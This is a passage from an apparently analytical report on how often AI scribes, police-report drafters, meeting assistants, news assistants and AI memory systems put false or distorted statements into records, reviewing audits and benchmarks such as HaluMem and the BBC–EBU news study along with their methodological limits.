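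Fox and colleagues describe two studies by scribe vendors in which the measured error rate depended on how the notes were reviewed. Vachhani and colleagues (2026) flagged 35.2% of notes, but only 9.1% when they counted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Bergman and colleagues (2026) reported errors in 24.4% of notes using a calibrated automated reviewer, but in 6.2% of the same notes when clinicians reviewed them unaided.

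A hospital that compares vendors' error rates may therefore be comparing their definitions of an error. Guidance from NHS England requires organizations to obtain a supplier's error rate before adopting a scribe, but according to Fox and colleagues it does not set a standard for measuring one. They cite a vendor that advertised a 90.2% score for capturing information, in which missing information counted as a defect only if it was major or critical.

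### From sentences to notes

Asgari and colleagues, who developed a scribe themselves, used GPT-4 to write 450 notes, trying 18 set-ups on 25 consultations each. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. In 84 of those sentences, the error could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it.

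The doctors classed 82 of these as invented facts and 20 as unsupported claims about causes. These 102 are fabrications as defined here, and they make up 0.78% of all the sentences. The other 89 were negations or details in the wrong context, which are distortions.

Asgari and colleagues report an omission rate of 3.45%, but that is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, so it is not directly comparable with the hallucination rate. The averages per note are easier to compare, at 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 hallucinated ones.

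A reader who relies on a whole note needs to know how likely it is to contain any error. If each sentence has the same probability *p* of containing one, and errors in different sentences are independent, then the probability that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a note of 20 sentences at the 1.47% rate, this is 1 − 0.9853^20, or about 26%. The table gives the result for other lengths, including 29 sentences, the average in this study.

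| Sentences in the note | At least one hallucination (1.47% per sentence) | At least one fabrication (0.78% per sentence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 8% |
| 20 | 26% | 15% |
| 29 | 35% | 20% |
| 40 | 45% | 27% |

Real errors are not independent, because a consultation with poor sound or a confusing history may produce several in the same note. When errors cluster like this, fewer notes are affected than the formula predicts. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, 31.3% of the 565 notes contained at least one error. If the estimated 265 distinct errors had been spread among the notes at random, about 37% would have contained at least one.

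The 1.47% is also an average across experiments, not the rate of any product. One set-up, in which GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. One of the best set-ups produced three. Asgari and colleagues developed their instructions by testing them repeatedly on the same kind of consultation, so the best results might not hold for new consultations. They also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced.

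### Doctors rating notes about their own patients

The studies described so far used simulated consultations. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied real appointments at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians who had volunteered to try a scribe drafted 7,545 notes with it and rated 356 of them.

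The physicians reported an omission in 18% of these notes, a hallucination in 11.5%, and wrongly included or misattributed material from the conversation in 9.3%. About two-thirds of the notes had no reported problem. The physicians also rated how much harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it. In 19 notes (5.3%), they rated at least one error 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, meaning a risk of serious harm. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan. Another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

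The 11.5% figure is the closest these studies come to a fabrication rate for real patients. However, the survey defined a hallucination as inaccurate information that nobody had discussed, so it left out fabrications that happened to be true. It also counted only hallucinations that the physicians noticed. They typically rated a draft from memory about four hours after the appointment, and a plausible detail might have seemed familiar by then.

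The sample may also be unrepresentative. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to rate 20 notes, which would have produced 620 ratings, but most physicians completed fewer. The physicians were also early adopters, who may have viewed the software more favourably than their colleagues did. But a physician who was in the room knows things that an auditor with a transcript does not, such as which examinations were done in silence.

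Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of the notes they audited, close to the 18% at Davis. The comparison is rough because the definitions differed. The Davis physicians counted anything they would have included themselves, whereas Fox and colleagues' panel rejected most of the omissions it considered.

### Tests of approved products in Ontario

Government buyers have also tested scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how Supply Ontario, a provincial agency, chose which products to approve for doctors to buy. The agency sent each vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals assessed the notes the vendors sent back, and the auditors reviewed the assessors' comments.

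All 20 approved vendors had submitted at least one inaccurate note, and the assessors found fabricated information in notes from nine of them. Some notes included referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned in the recordings. Others stated that there were "no masses found" or that the patient was anxious, although neither subject had come up. Notes from 12 vendors named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and notes from 17 left out important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

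The nine vendors make up 45% of those approved, but the share of notes containing fabrications could be lower. If each vendor submitted one note for each recording, there were 40 notes, and between 9 and 18 of them (23% to 45%) contained a fabrication. Two consultations are too few to reliably estimate how often the same products would make things up in a clinic.

The test may also have made the products look more accurate than they are. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that without a live demonstration, a vendor could have processed a recording several times or altered the result.

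Accuracy had little influence on which vendors won approval. It counted for 20 of the 530 available points, about 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still qualified. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. The auditors recommended giving accuracy more weight, setting minimum scores and requiring live demonstrations. Supply Ontario agreed with four of the five recommendations addressed to it and partly agreed with the other.

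A communiqué from the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research organization, reports its participants' caution that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025. The products have probably changed since then. An update could remove some errors and introduce others, which is also a reason to keep testing products after approval.

### Errors in notes that people write

Doctors also misremember, misunderstand and leave things out. A scribe's error rate shows whether the scribe makes records worse only when compared with the error rate of human-written notes, measured in the same way. Fox and colleagues list the lack of a human comparison among the limits of their audit.

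In one direct comparison (Palm and colleagues, 2025), reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of an AI scribe's notes and in 20% of physicians' notes on the same appointments. All of the study's authors had ties to the scribe's vendor, and reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note.

The 20% for physicians is surprisingly high. Some of those statements may have been inventions or mistakes, but others may have been correct observations that the physician never said aloud, such as an examination finding or something remembered from an earlier visit. A reviewer comparing the note with a recording would find no support for either kind. A scribe that works only from audio lacks this extra information, so an unsupported statement in its note is more likely to be an invention. The difference of 11 percentage points may therefore understate how much more often the scribe made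 things up, although nobody has tested this explanation.

Asgari and colleagues cite another baseline from Moramarco and colleagues, who found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. Asgari and colleagues counted fewer in their most accurate set-ups, one of which produced three hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note. They conclude that a carefully designed system can make fewer errors than people do. However, the two studies used different reviewers, and the experiments described earlier show how much a change of standard can affect a count. The comparison also sets the best of many machine set-ups against an average for people.

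UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study by US Veterans Health Administration researchers, led by Reddy and colleagues, in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians worked from audio recordings of five standardized primary care visits. Thirty reviewers scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher for all five visits, on accuracy as well as thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

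These are quality scores, so they don't show how many statements were false. They come from a modified version of a questionnaire called PDQI-9, and Fox and colleagues cite evidence that the original can be unreliable. In a 2017 study of emergency department notes, two raters' scores for the same note were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). Using 30 raters reduces the influence of any one person's taste, and chance disagreement would not easily explain a consistent result across all five visits. But the clinicians were writing up a recording for a study. In a clinic, they would also have had to examine the patient, make decisions and keep to a schedule, and their notes might have been worse.

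The evidence does not settle whether AI scribes make more errors than doctors do in ordinary practice. Human notes did better when the same reviewers judged both kinds, while the claim that machines do better rests on figures from separate studies. A convincing test would compare both kinds of note from the same real appointments, judge them by the same published standard, and allow for things the doctor knew but did not say.

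### What is known about harm to patients

Asgari and colleagues, like Taylor and colleagues, rated errors by the harm they could do if nobody corrected them. Fox and colleagues used a model to grade their verified errors and classed 476 of 617 as critical, but their earlier filters had already removed most of the minor ones. None of these figures measures how many patients were harmed.

A fabricated statement can injure someone only if the clinician who signs the note leaves it in and someone then relies on it and chooses worse care as a result. The draft at Davis that included an instruction for a patient to take aspirin would do no harm if the physician deleted the line. If the line stayed in the record, the outcome would depend on whether the patient followed the advice and whether aspirin was dangerous for that person. A later section examines whether clinicians catch such errors before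 signing.

Such a chain of events is plausible. Topaz and colleagues describe a case in which a wrong word from older dictation software led to an unnecessary procedure, but the case does not show how often today's scribes cause similar harm.

Researchers have rarely measured how often AI medical scribes get the record wrong. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues in which only one of 30 studies of medical summarization analysed risks to patient safety. Larger studies of scribes do not necessarily check the notes for errors either. Fox and colleagues mention a randomized trial by Lukac and colleagues (2025) that included 48,349 visits with a scribe but used surveys, not an audit of the notes, to learn about errors.

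The audits discussed here did not follow patients after their appointments, so they cannot show how often errors in the notes cause harm. To measure that, researchers would need the original recordings to identify false statements in signed notes. They would then have to trace those errors into later prescriptions, referrals and treatment, and compare the results with what happens after doctors write the notes themselves.

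## False statements in police reports, social work files, meeting notes and news summaries

Police officers, social workers and office staff now use software that works much like a medical scribe, and AI assistants summarize the news for the public. Researchers have counted errors in large samples of meeting notes and news summaries, but the police and social work accounts discussed here describe particular errors without giving an error rate.

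### Police reports

Draft One, a product of the police equipment company Axon, drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. Code Four, a rival from a start-up, uses the video as well. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that in one Utah department, the officer edits and approves the draft, then pastes it into the department's database, where a supervisor and the records staff review it. Prosecutors and defence lawyers later work from the signed report.

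The best-known error also comes from Utah, but there are two versions of the story. In FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a Heber City sergeant said a draft report had an officer turning into a frog because the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated this account. According to The Park Record, Heber City's police chief told the city council a similar story in late October 2025, shortly before his own department began its trial. He had heard it from his son-in-law, who worked for the police in West Jordan. In his version, the film was a Harry Potter film, and a magic book also granted wishes. There may have been two drafts, or the story may have changed departments as people retold it. Neither outlet published the draft.

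In both versions the words came from the recording, so the error is a distortion. The software treated a film's dialogue as part of the incident. Checking the draft against a transcript might not expose the error, because the transcript would contain the same dialogue. Any officer would notice a frog in the report, but could easily mistake a line about a gun from a television drama for something a suspect said.

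FOX 13 News also watched the Heber City police stage a traffic stop to test the software. The draft was fairly normal but still needed corrections, which the article does not list. Axon has published a claim that it could not detect a significant difference between races in the completeness, consistency or wording of drafts. The Park Record could not find the fuller report that the company had promised in 2024. Neither the test nor Axon's claim shows how often drafts contain false statements.

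Officers may find some errors hard to catch. A Heber City sergeant who tried Draft One thought its reports were more detailed than his own, because an officer writing from memory keeps only the key facts. But an officer who doesn't remember a detail would have to watch the footage again to check it. Officers nevertheless confirm, in Draft One's standard closing statement, that the report matches their recollection. David Ferguson, who heads an association of Utah defence lawyers, worries that reading the draft could alter an officer's memory, so that the officer later testifies to the software's version of events.

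The sheriff's office in neighbouring Summit County tested a setting that inserts obvious errors into every draft and makes deputies correct them before continuing. The office considered the setting necessary, but it reduced the time saved, and the office dropped the product after the trial. Heber City had the setting off during its own trial. By May 2026, its chief was saying that reports that used to take an hour took about ten minutes (KPCW, *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*, 2026). Neither department published timings, but their experiences suggest that some of the advertised time saving comes from checking less.

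Draft One does not retain its original draft. Someone with the footage can still find errors in the signed report, but cannot tell whether the software or the officer introduced them. No one can count the errors that officers removed either, so the software's error rate is hard to measure after the fact. More departments are trying Draft One. KSL's *AI revolution*, based on a survey of Utah's 25 largest police agencies, reports pilots in South Jordan, West Valley and Provo.

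### Social work files

Social workers use transcription tools to record conversations with the people in their care and to draft notes of what was said and decided. The notes go into the person's official file, which other staff use to make decisions about care. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a campaign group's summary, reports that 85 UK local authorities use the tools, citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies data and AI.

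For its study, published in February 2026, the institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organization. Staff liked the tools because they saved time on paperwork. Writing for the institute, Parker (*Scribe and prejudice?*, 2026) argues that they could let social workers spend considerably more time with people. But the researchers also warned of a "great risk" of inaccurate information entering care records (Information for Practice, *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*, 2026).

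In the most serious example, CARE describes false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. The summary does not explain how they arose. A tool might have invented the warning, dropped a "no", or attributed one person's words to another. Whatever the cause, a colleague who read the warning would have reason to treat the person as at risk, and in a family's file it could count against a parent.

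Interviews are a good way to discover that such errors happen and how staff deal with them, but they cannot establish how often, because social workers can only report the errors they noticed. To measure the rate, researchers would have to compare notes with recordings, as auditors have done for medical scribes. Councils do not seem to be measuring it either. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

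Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for false statements in AI-generated notes. That gives them a reason to check each note carefully, but doing so uses up some of the time savings that made the tools attractive.

### Meeting notes

A meeting assistant can use a transcript to write minutes or to answer questions such as who agreed to do what. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested the question answering. They work for Microsoft, which sells such an assistant, and they observe that organizations increasingly treat the answers as authoritative records.

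Their method searches for questions that an assistant gets wrong. One model chooses a kind of reasoning to test, such as recalling who made a remark or putting events in order. It bases this choice on the results so far, without access to the transcript. A second step writes a natural question of that kind and discards it if it can't be answered from the transcript. The assistant answers, and a separate model scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness. A score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure. The results guide the next round, up to a limit of 200 questions per transcript.

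Khairy and colleagues ran this on 20 transcripts of product design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions.

| Assistant | Questions that produced a failure | Failures scored 2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 5.2% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.3% | 39% |

The search deliberately targeted weak points, so these are not rates for everyday use. In a comparison on five transcripts, the full method found failures in 7.1% of questions, while choosing the kinds of reasoning at random found them in 2.9%. The figures also include accurate answers that left out something important. The assistants worked from existing transcripts, so the test did not cover mistakes in recording or transcribing a live meeting.

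Of 1,049 failures, 27.3% were paraphrases that sounded more certain than the transcript allowed, 16.9% were unjustified claims about quantity, and 16.0% attributed words to the wrong speaker. The first and last of these are distortions. Invented action items, which are fabrications, were less common overall, but Khairy and colleagues single them out as the characteristic failure of GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three models. A better model may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of them may be tasks that nobody assigned.

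The failure rate also varied by type of meeting. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 7.0% of questions about product design meetings and 3.4% of those about parliamentary sessions, where people take turns to speak. However, 41% of its failures on parliamentary sessions were severe, compared with 22% on product design meetings.

A language model scored the answers. When it was checked on a separate set of test answers, about 15% of those it marked as failures were acceptable according to the reference ratings, and it missed about a fifth of the real failures. Other models supplied the reference ratings, and Khairy and colleagues audited them against the transcripts. Newer assistants have since replaced all three assistants tested. Some of the difficulty may come from the meetings themselves, because when Khairy and colleagues put the failed questions to five models from several developers, all five failed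 on 124 of the 1,047 questions left after removing duplicates.

### News summaries

When asked about the news, an AI assistant may search for articles and combine them into an answer. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that 21% of UK adults had used an AI tool for news in the past month.

The largest test of such answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, asking each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

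They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%, and an answer could have more than one. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for each of the others, which raised the overall sourcing figure considerably.

None of these percentages measures fabrication alone. The accuracy figure combines hallucinated details with outdated information, according to the EBU's (2025) press release. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, an error that can come from an old but genuine article. The sourcing figure includes claims that the cited article does not support, which would be fabrications under the definition used here, but also answers with no links.

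Errors in quotations are the closest measure of invention, because a reader can compare a quotation word for word with its source. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it, which is about 5% of all answers. This measure is still too broad, because it also counts altered and misattributed quotations. One answer from Perplexity about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham attributed statements to the Unite union and the city council that the journalists could not find anywhere. It also changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" in a real quotation from the union's leader.

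The broadcasters have a stake in the findings because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The EBU and BBC also acknowledge that the request to use the broadcasters' own reporting may have encouraged Gemini to credit them without a link. However, the report's examples are specific enough to check, and *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish replication with similar results.

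The assistants had improved since the BBC's first test in December 2024. Among answers rated by the BBC, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, although the two rounds used different product versions and somewhat different methods. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU's study was still being used as evidence in July 2026. The models tested in the study were out of date by then, so its percentages may not describe current assistants.

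### What separates the settings

A reader can check a news answer in minutes if it links to a real article. A defence lawyer can compare a police report with the body-camera footage, but Ferguson expects this to add to the workload of already overworked public defenders. Meeting notes can be checked for as long as the organization keeps the transcript. In social work, if a council deletes the recording once the note is in the file, the family can challenge the note only from memory.

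The people described also differ in how soon they can object. Someone who attended a meeting can open the notes that afternoon and point out that they never agreed to a task. A defendant normally sees the police report through a lawyer, after the decision to charge. People in the UK have a legal right to request their social work file, but they may not think to do so until a decision goes against them. A person in the news can read the original article, but not the answers assistants give other people about it.

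False statements take more work to correct the longer they stay on file, because people act on them. Deleting an invented task from meeting notes takes seconds if nobody has started work on it. Once a false suicide warning has influenced a care plan, someone has to correct the file and also find and reconsider the decisions that relied on it.

Errors in an assistant's news answers are harder to correct than errors in a published article, because the assistant writes a new answer for each person who asks. In the EBU and BBC test, ChatGPT answered a question about Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction a court had quashed after 38 years. It wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after he was cleared, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was under way. The journalist who rated the answer called it unfair to the police and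 thought it would lead to an editorial complaint. If the BBC had published that sentence, it could have corrected the article for later readers, but a correction on its website would not change an answer ChatGPT had already given.

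## How errors enter a memory store during extraction and updating

An AI assistant usually saves a memory entry without anyone reading a draft first. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about 65 people. Only 4% followed a message with an explicit memory command, such as "remember". Users can review and delete entries only after the software has saved them.

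### From conversation to memory entry

Most systems write memories in two steps. *MemFactory* (2026), a software framework for building such systems, calls the components that perform them the extractor and the updater. The extractor reads the conversation and writes candidate entries. The updater compares each candidate with the stored entries, then adds it, changes an existing entry, deletes an outdated or contradicted one, or does nothing. The system introduced in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model the same four choices, according to the prompt reproduced in *ElasticMem* (2026).

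Suppose the patient from the invented telephone consultation also uses an AI assistant. She tells it that she has checked the packet and takes 20 mg of lisinopril a day, that her cough has gone, and that she wants an easy walk near her home in York for when her sister Ruth visits. The assistant suggests three routes and adds that the second would suit her dog. She has never mentioned a dog and does not own one. She thanks the assistant and asks how long the second walk takes.

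| Candidate entry | Closest existing entry | Updater's decision |
|---|---|---|
| "User takes 20 mg of lisinopril a day." | "User takes 10 mg of lisinopril a day." | Change the old entry |
| "User's cough has gone." | "User has a dry cough." | Delete the old entry |
| "User lives in York." | "User lives in York." | Do nothing |
| "User has a sister called Ruth." | None | Add |
| "User has a dog." | None | Add |

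The entry about the dog is a fabrication, because the assistant's remark does not count as support. The extractor made the mistake, and the updater is unlikely to catch it. Mem0 prompts the model to compare new facts with the existing memory, which can reveal a duplicate or a contradiction, but nothing in the store contradicts this entry. To catch the error, the software would have to check the conversation to see who mentioned the dog.

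An extractor can also misread the user's own words. In an example from Chen and colleagues, whose HaluMem test is described below, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike of them, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". This is a distortion, because the dislike was real but the user had changed their mind.

Updating adds risks. If the extractor misses the patient's new dose, the updater never receives it and the old dose stays. If the updater matches a candidate to the wrong entry, it can overwrite a fact that was still true. The design described in *Uni-Mem* (2026) overwrites the old text, as Mem0's updates did. *MemTrace* (2026) concluded from an automated error analysis of Mem0 that revising entries this way loses dates, exact wording and the sources of facts. Repeated rewriting can add to these losses.

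In April 2026, Mem0 announced a version whose extraction step only adds entries, which avoids overwriting a good entry with a bad one. But entries for a 10 mg dose and a 20 mg dose would both remain in the store, and the model answering a later question would have to work out which was current.

### Testing each step separately

Developers often test a memory system by asking it questions after many conversations, but a wrong answer may not show which step failed. HaluMem (Chen and colleagues, November 2025, revised January 2026) tests extraction, updating and question answering separately.

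The test follows 20 fictional users. Software gave each user a job, health problems, relationships and tastes, then a series of events that changed some of them. It turned the events into conversations with an assistant and listed the memories a system should store from each conversation. One user, Martin, tells the assistant that his job as a director at a consulting company is harming his mental health. The reference memory records that he is considering a career change for this reason, and replaces an earlier one that mentioned only his health in general.

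The shorter of the two datasets, HaluMem-Medium, has 30,073 rounds of dialogue, 3,467 questions and 14,948 reference memories, of which 3,122 are updates. The conversations also contain 2,648 distractors, which are false details, similar to true ones, that the assistant mentions and the user neither confirms nor corrects. The dog in the invented conversation is an example. The longer dataset, HaluMem-Long, adds unrelated material such as mathematics problems until each user's history reaches about a million tokens.

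Each memory system receives the conversations in date order. After each conversation, GPT-4o compares the entries the system has written with the reference memories. To test an update, the software retrieves the ten most relevant entries, and GPT-4o checks whether they contain the new version. To test question answering, the software retrieves 20 entries, and GPT-4o writes an answer from them and then judges it.

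Three of the measures concern extraction:

memory recall = *C* / *R*

memory accuracy = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

false memory resistance = *M* / *D*

*R* is the number of memories the system should have stored, and *C* is the number it stored correctly. *n* is the number of entries it extracted. Each entry gets a score *s* of 1 if it is fully supported, 0.5 if it is partly supported, and 0 if it is unsupported. *D* is the number of distractors, and *M* is the number of distractors the system left out.

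In the invented conversation, the patient gave three new facts: her dose, the end of her cough and her sister's name. The extractor found all three, so its recall is 100%. Four of its five candidates were supported, so its accuracy is 80%. It accepted the only distractor, so its false memory resistance is 0%.

### Results on the shorter dataset

Chen and colleagues tested six systems but could not measure extraction for Zep, because it offers no way to list the entries it wrote from a particular conversation.

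| System | Memory recall | Memory accuracy | False memory resistance | Correct updates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% |

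Accuracy was below 62% for every system tested, and every system answered fewer than 70% of the questions correctly. MemOS did best on recall, updates and answers but worst at resisting false memories.

Memory systems face a trade-off between remembering more and accepting fewer unconfirmed details, and a system that stored nothing would have a perfect false memory resistance score. MemOS stored 71,793 entries, nearly five for every reference memory, and accepted 55% of the distractors. Memobase accepted only 19%, but it also missed most of what it should have stored.

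The same pattern appears within single systems on HaluMem-Long. Mem0 wrote far fewer entries there, and its false memory resistance rose from 56.8% to 87.7% while its recall fell from 42.9% to 3.2%. MemOS's recall rose to 81.9%, while its resistance fell to 28.9%.

Mem0 stored 42.9% of the true memories and 43.2% of the distractors. Mem0-Graph, Supermemory and Memobase also stored a slightly larger share of the distractors than of the true memories. Only MemOS stored a clearly larger share of the true memories, at 74.1% against 55.1% of the distractors. The comparison is rough because the two measures may treat partly correct entries differently, but it suggests that most of these systems barely distinguished facts the user had supplied from mistakes the assistant had made.

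### Why accuracy is low but target precision is high

HaluMem also reports target memory precision, which is scored like memory accuracy but counts only entries on subjects that the reference memories cover. These scores were between 86% and 92%, while accuracy over all entries was 62% or less.

Mem0, MemOS and Memobase were usually right about subjects on the reference list, and most of the unsupported material was in their additional entries. According to the published counts, Mem0 extracted 16,291 entries, of which 10,556 were on reference subjects and scored 86.3% on average. For the overall average to be 60.9%, the other 5,735 must have averaged about 14%. The same calculation gives about 14% for the additional entries from MemOS and 4% for those from Memobase.

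GPT-4o could accept an entry that was missing from the reference list if the dialogue supported it. The scoring may have been too lenient, because the instructions allowed support from anywhere in the dialogue, including the assistant's words. GPT-4o could therefore have counted "User has a dog" as supported in the accuracy score, even though the same entry would count against the system's false memory resistance.

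### Why few wrong updates is a weak reassurance

HaluMem classifies each required update as correct, hallucinated or omitted. Most systems omitted the majority of updates. Hallucination rates were low, at 1.15% for Supermemory and 0.55% or less for the other systems, but they are shares of all required updates, including the omitted ones.

Memobase got 5.2% of the updates right and hallucinated 0.55%, so almost one in ten of the updates that GPT-4o judged either correct or hallucinated was a hallucination. The equivalent figure was about 7% for Supermemory and under 1% for MemOS, so the low overall hallucination rate is more impressive for MemOS than for the other two. These shares exclude updates that a system attempted but left incomplete, because HaluMem counts those as omissions.

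An omitted update can also leave a false statement in the store. If a patient's dose changes from 10 mg and the system never records the new dose, the old entry stays and looks as reliable as before. Chen and colleagues attribute most omissions to poor extraction, because a system cannot update a memory it never stored. Those omissions would leave no old entry behind, so the omission rate does not measure how many outdated entries remained.

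Missing memories can lead to wrong answers too. Memobase accepted the fewest distractors, but 30.0% of the answers based on its entries were hallucinated, compared with 15.2% for MemOS. GPT-4o may have guessed when the retrieved entries did not contain the answer. Memobase could also supply at most 500 tokens of text per question in the test, which may have contributed.

### How far to trust the test

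HaluMem's users and conversations are synthetic, and the conversations contain traps. A real assistant might make fewer false remarks about its user, or real users might correct more of them. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how often products store false memories in ordinary use.

GPT-4o helped to prepare the user profiles, wrote the answers and judged the results, so its errors could affect several parts of the test. Eight human annotators checked the reference memories and questions for 700 conversations, just over half of the shorter dataset, and rated 95.7% of the items as correct. They did not check GPT-4o's scores.

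Chen and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome. Six of the nine work for MemTensor, the Shanghai company behind MemOS, and seven of the nine names also appear on the paper that introduced the system, *MemOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025). They did report MemOS's poor false memory resistance, and they released their data and code. But whoever designs a test decides which memories are worth storing, and those decisions could favour a system built by the same people.

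### Later scores

Developers of newer systems have reported much better results. *MemReader* (2026) reports 96.6% recall on HaluMem-Medium and 94.6% correct updates for its larger model, and 95.7% accuracy for a smaller one. The low figures of 2025 were therefore not a fixed limit. However, MemOS still produced the most correct answers in that comparison, so almost complete extraction did not by itself lead to better answers.

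Other systems improved less. *DeltaMem* (2026) reports 35.1% correct updates for one version of its system, and Yang and colleagues report 46.8% for TRUSTMEM, which checks each change to the store. Poor extraction cannot explain every missed update. In *DeltaMem*'s table, LightMem scored higher than Mem0 on extraction (70.8 against 57.3 on a measure that combines recall and target precision) but made only 7.4% of updates correctly, compared with Mem0's 25.5%.

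The trade-off between recall and false memories persists. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) presents MOSAIC, which had the highest recall (90.7%) and the highest rate of correct updates (83.3%) among the systems compared on HaluMem-Long. However, its accuracy and resistance to false memories were below those of the best competing systems.

### When a suggestion becomes a user's instruction

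HaluMem's distractors are false facts, but a memory system may also record an assistant's sensible suggestion as something the user wanted, even though the user ignored it. A separate team, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), tested this in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. In one scenario, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without checking with the user first. The user accepts in one version of the history and moves on without answering in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

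The researchers built 160 scenarios of this kind and tested four memory systems with four language models. No combination behaved correctly in both versions more than 23% of the time. Good results on ordinary memory tests were a poor predictor of performance on these scenarios. With the same language model, MemOS scored 75% on a test of updated facts but 11% here.

When two complete AI agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored a suggestion that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent and model. Such an entry is a distortion, because the assistant did make the suggestion but the user never agreed to it. With one of the models, turning memory on made Hermes 14 percentage points more likely to carry out an ignored suggestion, and OpenJarvis 11 points more likely.

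Chen, Chen and colleagues found that users in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, did not respond to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals. Users accepted another 41.3% only implicitly, for example by carrying on as if the matter were settled. A system that stored only explicitly accepted proposals would avoid many false entries but miss some real agreements.

Faulty memory writing causes only some of the errors. When the models had the complete conversation instead of stored entries, the evidence of what the user had accepted was available in 71% of the cases they got wrong. The share of errors that the researchers traced to information lost during writing ranged from 5% for the A-Mem system to 46% for LangMem.

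In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the memory-writing step on its own with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a claim or preference. In the other, the same claim came only from another source, such as an outside document or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. Seven models then wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems.

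In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one entry gave a claim more authority than its source justified, for example by recording someone else's report as a fact the user had supplied. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the claims that the user had not adopted, stored 17.8% with too much authority, and stored 8.2% with their status clear. They therefore misrepresented the status of about two-thirds of the unadopted claims they stored. The only combination without an error had left out all 350 claims, so its success is misleading in the same way as that of an empty store in HaluMem.

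When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim and told the models to keep it, the models gave 55.8% of the claims too much authority. Adding an instruction to preserve who made the claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it cut this to 9.9%, with almost no change in how many claims the models kept. Similarly, the writing rules in *DyadMem* (2026) recommend recording that the user "accepted the assistant's dinner plan" and require entries to distinguish what someone plans to do from what they have done.

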